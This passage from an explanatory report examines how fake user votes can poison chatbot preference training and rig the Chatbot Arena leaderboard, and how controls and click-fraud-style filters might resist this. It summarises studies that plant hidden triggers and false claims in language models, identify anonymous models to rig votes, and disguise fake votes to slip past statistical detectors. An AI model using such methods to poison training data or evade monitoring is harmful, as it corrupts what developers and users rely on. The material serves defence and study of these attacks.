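| Invented animals, open-ended | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

The third row should worry developers most, because a hundred votes among 10,000 more than doubled the rate at which the model picked a false headline. However, each question offered only two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. People usually ask chatbots open-ended questions, such as what happened to the stock market, rather than asking them to choose between two statements. In that kind of test, the same model kept giving its old answers even when 40% of the data was poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned records, half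 of the dataset, the false claim appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

The insecure code differs because the model wrote it in answer to open-ended requests. The flaw was a setting that stops a program from checking a website's security certificate. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier because the model already knew both ways of writing it, and the votes only had to make one more likely. An invented animal contradicts what the model already knows. Their explanation agrees with the finding in *Best-of-Venom* that an attack's success depends on how often the model already produces the wanted text.

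If this explanation is right, an established headphone brand has a better chance of benefiting from fake votes than an unknown one. A chatbot already recommends the established brand sometimes, so votes could make it recommend the brand more often. A brand that the chatbot never mentions is more like the invented animal. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment did not include product recommendations.

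The attack had much less effect with DPO (11%) than with KTO (65%) on the same data, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. The DPO test shows that the attack is not limited to one training method, but it is weak evidence that a few hundred votes would noticeably change a model trained with DPO.

The votes came from a program, not from people using a live chatbot. The attack records also repeated a small set of claims in much the same wording, and the experiment included no step to remove these records. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such tests would have missed the attack.

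### Does the count matter, or the rate?

A developer needs to know whether the effect of fake votes depends on their number or on their share of all votes. Suppose 100 fake votes can change a model trained on 10,000 honest ones. If the number matters, 100 would still be enough among 10 million honest votes, and collecting more honest feedback would give no protection. If the share matters, the attacker would need 100,000.

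The table shows both figures. The counts for Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are approximate because those papers report percentages.

| Experiment | What the attacker does | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | Reverses chosen labels | 90 | 0.3% | Worst response outscores the others |
| Wu and colleagues, language model | Reverses chosen labels | 300 | 1% | Target response chosen 93% of the time |
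| Wang and colleagues | Reverses chosen labels | 16,500 | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Rando and Tramèr | Adds a trigger and reverses labels | 2,100 | 5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds a trigger and reverses labels chosen with model access | 212 | 0.5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Reverses chosen labels, no trigger | 10,600 | 25% | More harmful answers in general |
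| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | Writes responses | 2,000 | 4.6% | All 6 positive attacks reach 95% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | Writes responses | 3,500 | 1% | 4 of 6 positive attacks reach 95% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Writes prompts and votes | 100 | 1% | False headline chosen 73% of the time |

The best evidence that the count matters comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden trigger stayed nearly constant across these sizes. If the count is constant, the poisoned share of the largest dataset is about 43 times smaller than that of the smallest. They found the same pattern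 in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Neither test involved votes or a reward model.

Hillel and colleagues make the same argument for votes. The false headline's share was 81% with 200 poisoned records in 2,000 (10%), and still 73% with 100 poisoned records among 10,000 honest ones (1%).

Other evidence suggests that the poisoning rate matters more. Rando and Tramèr trained a model for two passes at a 3% poisoning rate, which exposed it to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%. The attack was still weaker, and they suggest that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so this is not a direct test. In *Best-of-Venom*, 3,500 records at 1% were slightly less effective than 2,000 at 4.6%, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues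 (2025) in which the number of added records must grow in proportion to the original dataset.

Most of these results fit together if what matters is the honest feedback that conflicts with the attacker's goal. Suppose 300 honest users compare two headphones, and 180 prefer A while 120 prefer B. An attacker who wants a tie has to add 60 votes for B. If the developer collects a million more votes about recipes and homework, the attacker still needs 60. If the developer collects ten times as many votes on these two headphones, with the same split, the attacker needs 600. The attacker needs a fixed count as other subjects grow, but a fixed rate as the headphone votes grow. (In a real model the subjects share parameters, so votes about recipes have some effect on headphones, but usually a small one.)

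The same example shows why the counts in the table are not all comparable. An outsider who can only add votes needs 60 of them, while someone who can reverse existing labels needs only 30 reversals, because each one takes a vote from A and gives one to B.

Yang and colleagues prove something similar for their simplified version of DPO. Let g be the total strength with which the honest data would push the model away from the attacker's goal once it got there. One reversed label can shift the total push by at most 2β, so the attacker must reverse at least

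g / (2β)

labels. With g = 10 and β = 0.1, that is at least 50. Honest records that conflict with the attacker's goal make g larger. Records that have nothing to do with it leave g almost unchanged. The proof covers only these simple models, and the researchers' tests on real preference data used 50 to 401 records and no language model.

A hidden trigger is an extreme case because no honest user types it, so no honest feedback conflicts with the attack. This would explain why Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant count. The votes in *LLM Hypnosis* also conflicted with little honest feedback, since the researchers diluted them with general-purpose data and not with honest votes about the same headlines. At the other extreme, making a model more harmful without a trigger conflicts with nearly every honest label in a harmlessness dataset, and Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 25% to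 do it. The requirement in Nika and colleagues' analysis fits this explanation too, because doubling the size of a dataset with the same mix of subjects also doubles the number of conflicting records.

Rando and Tramèr are the exception, because they used a trigger and their attack on the language model still seemed to depend on the rate. This may be because, in reinforcement learning, the rate determines how often the model trains on prompts that contain the trigger. Settling the matter would require holding the number of fake votes constant while adding honest votes, first on other subjects and then on the same one.

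The total number of votes is therefore a poor measure of how safe a chatbot is from manipulation. If its users increase tenfold, it will usually get about ten times as many honest votes on popular headphones, which makes it harder to manipulate on that subject. It gains much less protection on subjects that may have no honest votes at all, such as a product launched last week, a small company or a rare programming error, so a sensible attacker would target those first.

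### What nobody has tested in public

The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and the best commercial models are much larger. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues saw almost none across a twentyfold range. But larger models have also learned more facts. If false claims are harder to plant when they contradict what a model has learned, a larger model might be less susceptible to invented facts, but it might be just as susceptible to a change in product recommendations.

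OpenAI and Meta combined users' votes with other rewards, while Zephyr-7B's training used no other reward. A second reward could cancel false votes that push a model toward less helpful or less safe answers. It would do little against false votes for one of two equally good headphones, because it would give the same score to an answer recommending either one.

Repeated training could strengthen or weaken an attack. In *Best-of-Venom*, the answers the attacker wanted usually became more common with each round, because the model trained on its own poisoned output. A live chatbot also has honest users, who may start to vote against a bad answer as they see it more often. This would work better against broken code, which users notice when it fails, than against a plausible headphone recommendation, since few users buy two pairs to compare them. None of the experiments included honest users who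 react to the poisoned model.

Attackers of a commercial system would know less than most of the simulated attackers. They could not read the dataset or pick out the most influential records, but they could test the released model after each update and repeat whatever seemed to work.

Finally, commercial systems may have filters that outsiders do not know about. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge this and say they contacted the major developers about the attack. Developers also do not normally publish the most basic figure needed to apply these experiments to a real product, which is the number of honest votes it receives on a given subject.

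## Making each fake vote cost more

An attacker who needs 60 fake votes to bring two headphones level will compare the price of those votes with the profit from selling more headphones. A developer can raise the price by restricting who may vote, how often, and what they have to do first. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, express the cost of an attack as

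cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (cost of each action) + preparation.

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is how many actions one account can take before the site stops it, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An action is either a vote or a request for answers to vote on. Login and phone checks raise the price of an account, rate limits lower m, and puzzles raise the cost of each action.

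Advertising networks have fewer options because they cannot make people log in before clicking on an ad. A chatbot developer usually can.

| Control | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Login with an email or social media account | Very little, since these accounts are easy to get | A few seconds, and some loss of anonymity |
| Phone verification | About $0.10 to $5 per account, depending on the country | Giving the developer a phone number |
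| Payment history | At least one subscription per account | The same, so people who use the free version have no vote |
| Minimum account age | Planning ahead, or buying older accounts | New users' votes count late or never |
| Rate limit | More accounts for the same number of votes | Nothing for most people, who vote rarely |
| CAPTCHA | Some computer time | Several seconds per puzzle |
| Proof of personhood | Finding a real person for each account | An identity check or a body scan |

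### Phone numbers cost cents

Many sites text a code to each new user's phone, on the assumption that few people have many numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* describes a thriving market that defeats this check, in which vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive the codes and pass them on to buyers. The same research team tracks prices for more than 500 platforms in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index.

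According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, the headphone seller's 30 accounts would cost $3 with British numbers and $148 with Japanese ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements.

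A developer benefits from those rules only if it refuses cheaper foreign numbers, because otherwise the attacker can buy British ones. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost about $1 on average because other users can see the phone number and its country, so a campaign aimed at one country needs local numbers. Votes on a chatbot don't show a phone number's country. The announcement doesn't include a price for a chatbot account, but one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so the price is probably closer to the $0.08 to $0.12 that vendors charge for a Facebook, X or Amazon account.

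When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Blocking virtual numbers is therefore worthwhile, although it also excludes honest people who use them. If a vendor charged $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, a 21% success rate would raise the average price of a successful verification to $1.24.

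### CAPTCHAs no longer stop software

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free AI models on their own computer to pass 92.6% of 500 real sessions of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used version. They also showed that someone with no technical skill could pass it by instructing an AI assistant in plain language.

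Other designs are harder to solve. The best system in *CaptchaAgent* (2026) solved 46.8% of 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), special training raised an open model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%, compared with 56.8% for GPT-5.4, which had no such training. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports 71.0% on puzzles from real websites, also without a commercial model. The three papers used different sets of puzzles, so their results do not show which solver is best.

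Puzzles give the developer little protection even if the attacker's software solves only 46.8% of them, because an attacker who can try again needs about two attempts on average to solve one. They would burden honest users more than the attacker. If each of Fern's 60,000 monthly thumbs votes required a ten-second puzzle, users would spend 167 hours a month on them, and many would stop voting. The seller's software would need a few minutes for its 30 votes.

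### Payment, waiting and proof of personhood

Suppose a Fern subscription costs $20 a month and only subscribers' votes count. The seller's 30 accounts would then cost $600 for a month, up from $7.80 when they needed only American phone numbers. But $600 would buy only 60 clicks at the $10 maximum the accounting firm offered for its ad, so a company with an advertising budget might well pay it.

A minimum account age costs attackers money only if they are in a hurry. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that attackers can open accounts early, give them a normal-looking history and reuse them for several campaigns. (Castle sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously.) Because Fern retrains monthly, its developer could store a new user's votes and count them once the account is 60 days old. This would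 delay honest votes without discarding any and give the developer two months to notice a group of suspicious accounts.

Attackers may also steal old accounts. Experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* considered verification and multi-factor authentication very effective against account theft in online advertising, though somewhat inconvenient for honest users.

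Proof of personhood is the strictest option. A trusted organisation checks that each person registers only once, for example by inspecting a government ID or scanning their irises, and issues a digital credential. Some designs let the holder prove to a website that they are a distinct person without revealing who they are. An attacker then has to recruit or pay a real person for every account. Japan's phone prices suggest identity checks can make fakes much more expensive, but people can still sell their credentials, as some annotators have sold their accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues conclude that stopping a rich attacker completely is almost impossible, because the attacker could hire many real users.

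Rate limits inconvenience few people. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used Chatbot Arena records containing about 1.67 million votes from 477,000 users, an average of 3.5 each. They suggest setting the limit near the number of votes a typical honest user casts, such as the median. A limit would not affect the headphone seller, who casts only one vote per account, but it would prevent the seller from saving money by casting all 30 votes from one account.

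### Why anyone would rig Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied these controls most thoroughly on Arena, a comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. According to its *FAQ*, the site reveals the names of the two anonymous models after each vote and ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. A false vote could also reach a training set. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

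A high rank on Arena's leaderboard is valuable publicity. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

People with no connection to an AI company can profit from fake votes too. On the betting site Polymarket, users can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Castle explains that the winner is the company with the top model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Fake votes would only have to stay in the count until then.

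Something similar may have happened with music. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart, and the betting site Kalshi paid out on that result. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has publicly shown that a bettor bought the streams, but if one did, the correction came too late to cancel the profit.

### Recognising an anonymous model

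To promote a model, an attacker must first know when that model is one of the two on the screen. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could identify a model's family more than 90% of the time by asking "Who are you?", but Chatbot Arena discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name.

The researchers trained a classifier for each combination of prompt and model to tell whether an answer came from that model. They collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mixture of the others, counted how often each word appeared, and fitted a simple statistical model to the counts. They held back a fifth of the answers for testing. On ordinary English prompts, the classifiers were right 92 to 96% of the time. With the best prompts, which often involved mathematics, programming or a language other than English, accuracy exceeded 95% for most of the 22 models.

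Next, they used the site's past votes to simulate an attacker. The attacker asked for comparisons, voted for the target when the classifier recognised it, and otherwise did not vote.

| Goal | Votes for or against the target | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the second-ranked model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Push the first-ranked model down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Raise the fifth-ranked model to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
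| Raise the fifth-ranked model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Raise the model in 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Each comparison draws two of the 129 models at random, so the attacker needs about 65 comparisons for each vote on the target. A headphone seller on Fern doesn't have this problem, since the seller chooses the subject of every conversation.

Newly released models are easier targets on Arena. The site shows new and leading models more often and can list a model after 1,000 votes, so an attacker would need fewer comparisons and have fewer honest votes to outweigh. A high rank also brings the most publicity at release.

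### What the attack would cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that, without any protection, raising the second-ranked model to first would cost $440, all of it for preparation. They used 200 prompts, and collecting enough answers to train classifiers cost at most $2.20 per prompt. Combining their formula with the Cambridge index's prices gives a rough idea of how much account controls would add to the cost of this attack.

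| Protection | Accounts needed | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| US phone number, 100 comparisons per account | 450 | $557 |
| US phone number, 10 comparisons per account | 4,500 | $1,610 |
| Japanese phone number, 10 comparisons per account | 4,500 | $22,625 |
| US phone number, 10 comparisons per account, new prompt every time | 4,500 | $100,170 |

The real cost would be higher, because the attacker also has to write software and hide that thousands of accounts share an owner. Still, a phone check with a generous limit of 100 comparisons adds only $117, and lowering the limit to 10 adds another $1,053.

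Requiring a new prompt each time would be far more effective if the attacker had to pay $2.20 for a new set of classifiers with every comparison, which would add $99,000 in total. But an attacker can avoid most of that cost by training one classifier that works across prompts, since changing prompts then costs almost nothing extra. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier to distinguish 25 models in a few hours on two high-end processors. It identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts that weren't in its training data.

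Chatbot Arena already had bot protection from Cloudflare, rate limits and a check for malicious users. Its developers then worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues to begin adding reCAPTCHA and login. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. An older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from when the site was called LMArena, describes the planned login as optional. An attacker can ignore an optional login unless votes cast without logging in count for less. In its current FAQ, Arena invites users to vote as often as they like, but it could still leave some of those votes out of the ranking.

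### Votes on other models

Voting only when the target model appears wastes more than 98% of comparisons, so Min and colleagues also used comparisons without it. Bradley-Terry calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

In the simplest case, the attacker votes against the model just above the target, which lowers that model's score and may let the target overtake it. Votes can also raise the target's score indirectly. Suppose the target has won half of its past comparisons with model S, so their scores will be similar. If the attacker votes for S against other models, S's score rises, and the target's rises with it because the scores still depend on those past comparisons. For each comparison, the attacker identifies both models and picks the vote that helps the target most.

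Min and colleagues tested this in simulations with about 1.7 million past votes and report that a few hundred new votes can raise a model's rank. With 20,000 new votes and known model names, their method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. It still raised them five or six places when the target never appeared. The targets started at around 92nd place on average, so the result does not mean that 20,000 votes would move a model from 11th to first.

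In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to identify models by their answers. The average gain was about five places if the attacker had the site's past votes, and about three with only the public scores.

They then tried three defences:

- The first suspended users who made the same choice 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent, but choosing at random avoids the rule.
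- The second was a statistical test that Huang, Nasr and colleagues had proposed. It calculates how probable a user's votes would be if the user were honest, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users look as unusual. This caught the version of the attack that uses past votes. But when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that uses public scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.
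- The third discarded votes that went against a strong favourite. When it discarded votes against any model with a better than 70% chance of winning, the attack still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten.

The last two defences also affect honest voters. The statistical test flags about 1% of them by design, which would be nearly 4,800 of the 477,000 people in the Chatbot Arena records. The vote filter is worse because, if 29% of honest users prefer the weaker of two models, it discards all their votes and makes the ranking look more certain than it is.

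Huang, Nasr and colleagues also suggested publishing slightly inaccurate scores. An attacker who copies the public ranking to appear honest would copy the errors too, and the site could detect this. Larger errors make detection easier but the ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a company that sells evaluations.

All these results come from simulations. They show that the weaknesses exist, but not what an attack on Arena would cost today.

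### Two votes can decide first place

The top of a ranking can be fragile even without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

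| Source of human votes | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by a version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. An attacker cannot delete other people's votes, so this result doesn't tell us how many fake votes an attack would need. But when two models are nearly tied, first place can mean very little, and a filter that wrongly removes a few honest votes can also change the winner.

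MT-bench was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this may be because its votes came from expert annotators who judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and wide gaps between models make any ranking more robust. The result therefore offers only modest support for replacing public voters with experts.

### Verified users or everyone

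Restricting votes to verified or paying users makes each fake vote more expensive, but it also removes honest votes that an attacker would otherwise have to outweigh. In the example of 300 honest users comparing two headphones, 180 vote for A and 120 for B. With free accounts at $0.26, the 60 fake votes needed for a tie cost $15.60. If only subscribers may vote and they make up 10% of the honest voters, the split becomes 18 to 12. The attacker then needs six accounts at $20 each, or $120, so the whole attack costs only about eight times as much even though each vote costs about 77 times as much.

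If only 1% of 300 honest voters subscribe, the three remaining votes might split two to one. An attacker could then force a tie with one $20 subscription, so the developer would have lost 297 honest votes for almost no protection.

Giving free users' votes less weight is a compromise, but the attacker will use whichever kind of account buys influence most cheaply. Suppose a free vote counts for a tenth of a subscriber's. If 10% of voters subscribe, A's lead is worth 11.4 subscriber votes. The attacker can cancel it with 114 free accounts for about $30, compared with $120 when only subscribers vote. To make free accounts no cheaper for the attacker than subscriptions, the developer would have to weight votes by price, so that a free vote counted for 0.013 of a subscriber's. The attack would then cost $134, but free users would have almost no influence.

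Subscribers may also have different preferences from other users. They might prefer more expensive headphones or ask more questions about work, and a model trained only on their votes would learn to give everyone the answers subscribers like. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite research in which crowd workers rated text very differently from school teachers, and they warn that people may use Chatbot Arena differently once they have to log in.

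For a general chatbot, the best default is probably a phone check that rejects virtual numbers, a low limit on votes per subject, and a delay before new accounts' votes count. These are a small burden on honest users. The developer can reserve payment or identity checks for subjects where a changed answer is worth a lot of money and enough verified users vote. It can also compare how verified and unverified users vote on the same subject. If the two groups agree, counting only verified users' votes would not change the result much. If they disagree, they may have different tastes, or someone may be buying accounts.

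## Filtering suspicious records and accounts

Higher costs will stop some attackers, but the developer still has to decide which votes to leave out of training. Advertising networks make a similar decision about every click. Tuzhilin examined Google's click filters in 2006 and concluded that nobody could write a definition of an invalid click that software could apply correctly in every case.

### Why no definition works

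The usual definitions of valid and invalid clicks depend on intent, which a click log doesn't record. A click that leads to a purchase is clearly valid, and a publisher's click on an ad on his own site is clearly invalid. But someone might click on an ad, leave, and soon click again to check a detail they could have remembered, without caring that the advertiser pays twice. Tuzhilin saw no technical way to decide whether the second click should count.

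A network can get around this by writing working rules and treating every click that breaks them as invalid. But if it publishes the rules, cheats can adjust their clicks to pass, and if it keeps them secret, advertisers cannot check their bills. Tuzhilin called this dilemma the fundamental problem of pay-per-click advertising. In 2006 Google gave advertisers daily totals of invalid clicks but would not tell them how it classified any individual click.

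Preference labels are even harder to judge than clicks. A click can lead to a purchase, while a vote for headphone B over headphone A may have no later event to confirm it. Unusual preferences can also be sincere, and even OpenAI's screened contractors often disagreed with one another. An honest owner of B and a fake account run by B's seller can submit identical votes, so a filter has to rely on circumstances such as the timing, the prompt and the account's history.

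Secrecy causes fewer problems with feedback than with ad clicks, because the developer doesn't bill anyone for votes. The developer can accept every vote and later leave some out of training without telling the people who cast them.

### Rules, anomalies and classifiers

Tuzhilin described three kinds of filter. The simplest is a rule written by an expert, such as Google's rule for double-clicks. Many people double-clicked on ads out of a habit they had learned from older versions of Windows, which required double-clicking. A second click a quarter of a second after the first cannot make a purchase more likely, because the visitor has had no time to reconsider. If the second click comes ten seconds later, the visitor may have gone back to compare products. The rule therefore needs a cutoff, and it isn't obvious whether that should be 0.5, 1 or 1.1 seconds.

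Google charged advertisers for the second click until March 2005, although it had filtered out third and later clicks from the start. Ending the charge noticeably reduced its revenue, and Tuzhilin could not see why Google had waited so long. Apart from this delay, he found that engineers set the filters' thresholds without input from the finance department. A chatbot developer has less of a conflict of interest because it earns nothing from a fake vote.

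The closest equivalent to a double-click in feedback is a second vote by the same account on the same response. It adds no information about what the user prefers, so the developer can keep only the latest vote. A rule that filters out votes cast too quickly is less certain. Nobody can read a 400-word answer in one second, but a user may see within ten seconds that it answers the wrong question.

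| Approach | Example with clicks | Equivalent with feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ignore a second click within a second of the first | Ignore a vote cast within a second of a long answer appearing | An attacker who guesses the cutoff can wait a little longer |
| Anomaly | Flag a person who clicks on an ad 100 times a week when four is normal | Flag an account that votes on headphones 100 times a month when four is normal | It flags enthusiasts and misses attackers who stay close to the average |
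| Classifier | Train software on past clicks known to be valid or invalid | Train software on past votes known to be honest or fake | Somebody has to find enough past examples of both |

In 2006 Google filtered clicks mainly with rules and anomaly detection. Tuzhilin thought it should also use classifiers, but some of its engineers doubted this was feasible. The hardest part was collecting a balanced sample of clicks known for certain to be valid or invalid.

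A chatbot developer would find this even harder, because there are no publicly confirmed poisoning campaigns to learn from. It could train a classifier on votes from accounts it has closed for spam, or on campaigns it pays people to stage, but the classifier would learn to recognise those kinds of votes and might miss a campaign that works differently.

### Google's four stages

Google first removed its employees' test clicks and clicks that it had recorded incorrectly. Leaving them in would have distorted the statistics on how well the filters worked. Fern's developer could likewise start by removing its employees' votes and any record with a missing response.

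Automatic filters came next and checked each click shortly after it happened. Google had three when it introduced payment per click in February 2002. It added three more between the summer of 2003 and January 2004, and others in early 2005. The filters had to keep up with a constant stream of clicks, so they could not run slow calculations or wait to see whether a visitor bought something.

Fern retrains once a month, so its developer can run every check on the whole month's votes before training begins. A developer that retrains within hours, as Cursor has done, has much less time for these checks.

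In late 2005 Google added alerts, which examined longer periods and more complex patterns. An alert only prompts a person to investigate and doesn't remove any clicks, so engineers could set it off on weaker evidence than a filter would need. In one case, the filters missed clicks on an advertiser's ads that came from several internet addresses in a partly coordinated way, but an alert caught them. A separate system monitored publishers and could close an account, send a warning or refer the case to an investigator.

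The last stage was manual review by a team of about two dozen people. When several investigators could not reach a decision, Google credited the advertiser for the clicks in question. If the evidence against a publisher was unclear, Google sent a warning and kept watching the account. When it closed a publisher's account, it refunded every click from that site over a certain period, including the valid ones.

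A developer could similarly leave a doubtful vote out of training without closing the account, so an honest user loses very little. Once the developer confirms that an account is fake, it could discard all of that account's votes, since an attacker may have cast some normal-looking ones as a disguise.

Fern's reviewers would have one advantage over Google's, because they could read the prompts. A reviewer would have good reason to be suspicious of several prompts that, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, ask the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and are each followed by a vote for the false one.

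They would also have fewer leads. Many of Google's investigations began when an advertiser noticed odd clicks and complained. Nobody is billed for fake votes, and a rival headphone company might not notice that Fern had stopped recommending its products until after the new model was released. Fern would have to rely on its alerts to detect the kinds of cases that advertisers reported to Google.

Google also improved its filters largely by studying the attacks they had missed. Tuzhilin considered this reasonable because Google could refund the advertisers, but he wrote that it would be unacceptable where the damage was irreversible. Fern's developer can retrain a model but cannot take back the answers the model has already given. The developer should therefore finish the slower checks before training and leave out any votes still under review.

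### Why simple filters caught so much

Tuzhilin was surprised by how simple most of the filters were, and at first he expected them to miss many attacks. He changed his mind because Google's earlier filters had missed only 2% to 3% of the invalid clicks that a recently added one could detect.

For example, if the new filter could detect 10,000 invalid clicks a day by itself, the older filters would already have caught 9,700 to 9,800 of them. This much overlap is plausible because a crude attack often looks suspicious in several ways. A simple program might click too often, at regular intervals and from an address that no ordinary customer uses. Any one of three filters could catch it, so each filter can be simple and miss many invalid clicks.

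The overlap does not prove that few invalid clicks got through. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fake clicks are crude and 100 are skilled. If the old filters catch all the crude clicks and the new filter looks for the same signs, it will find nothing new, even though 10% of the fakes still get through. Tuzhilin also noted that the later stages found relatively few additional invalid clicks, but acknowledged that they might have worked badly. He judged Google's efforts reasonable but wrote that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist.

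He thought the filters succeeded because most attackers are not very skilled. He suggested that types of fraud might follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common type occurs half as often as the first, the tenth occurs a tenth as often, and so on. A few simple types would then account for a large share of invalid clicks, though simple filters might miss the "long tail" of rare types. He called this a working hypothesis and had no data from Google to support it.

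Even under this hypothesis, rare types of attack could together produce a large share of invalid clicks. If there were 1,000 types of attack and Zipf's law held exactly, the ten most common would produce 39% of invalid clicks and the top 100 would produce 69%. The 900 rarest types would produce the remaining 31%.

The fake votes a filter misses matter more in feedback than in clicks, because fake votes on a model's answers differ so much in their effect. A filter could catch thousands of careless or automated votes, which mostly add noise, and miss the one campaign that changes the model's answers. The percentage of fake votes it catches would then overstate how well it protects the model.

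### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Media Rating Council, an American non-profit that sets standards for measuring audiences and ads, gives the advertising industry separate requirements for common fraud and skilled fraud. According to *Explaining Media Rating Council* (Rijo, 2026), the council introduced the distinction in 2015 and revised the standard in 2020.

The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines general invalid traffic as traffic that routine checks can identify, for instance by comparing addresses with a list of known data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic requires advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or human investigation to detect. It includes clicks from infected computers, organised groups of paid clickers and software that imitates a real person. Every company the council accredits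 must filter general invalid traffic. The council strongly encourages filtering sophisticated invalid traffic too, and requires it for some types of measurement. If the industry finds a routine way to detect a sophisticated method, the council can move that method into the general category.

For Fern, general fakes would include duplicate votes and votes from a script running in a data centre. The headphone seller's 30 accounts would probably count as sophisticated if people operated them from ordinary phones and cast one vote from each. Such accounts are cheap to verify, so an attack can be both inexpensive and hard to detect.

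The Media Rating Council tries to prevent attackers from learning how detection works. In its standard, the council expects companies to remove sophisticated invalid traffic some time after detecting it, and asks them to report only a total for each campaign. It also requires filtering after an ad has appeared, and in several instances discourages filtering beforehand.

Fern's developer can do the same by accepting every vote and removing the suspicious ones in a monthly batch. If the developer closed an account minutes after a suspicious vote, the attacker could work out which vote triggered the filter.

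Accreditation also partly addresses the secrecy problem. Tuzhilin had suggested that independent auditors could check clicks for advertisers. The council's standard relies on auditors who can inspect a company's detection methods without publishing them, and Google's *Description of Methodology* lists invalid clicks among the figures its accreditation covers. An auditor could examine a chatbot developer's vote filters in the same way.

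The council's tolerance for error would be too high for training data, however. The council generally treats invalid traffic, or mistakes in detecting it, as material when it reaches 5% of reported activity, although it expects companies to look for smaller errors too. An advertiser with 5% fake clicks loses about 5% of its money, but Wu and colleagues took control of a reward model's ranking by reversing just 0.3% of its training labels.

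### What a modern classifier adds

Classifiers have become much better since Tuzhilin recommended them. In *Multimodal and Contrastive Learning for Click Fraud Detection* (2021), Li, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on 2.5 million clicks from the shopping site Alibaba.com and tested it on about 750,000 later clicks, a tenth of them fraudulent.

Their data show why a single threshold is not enough. About 55% of the fraudulent clicks came from internet addresses with at least ten clicks a day, compared with 12% of the genuine clicks. But genuine clicks were nine times as common overall, so if a rule removed every click from those addresses, about two-thirds of the removed clicks would be genuine.

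The classifier combined statistics about the click, the pages the user had visited beforehand, and the links between internet addresses, browser cookies and devices. It caught 85.4% of the fraudulent clicks, and 98.7% of the clicks it flagged were fraudulent. An older method that used only the click statistics caught 40.3%. The page history was the most useful of the three kinds of evidence. Without it, the classifier caught 73.5%.

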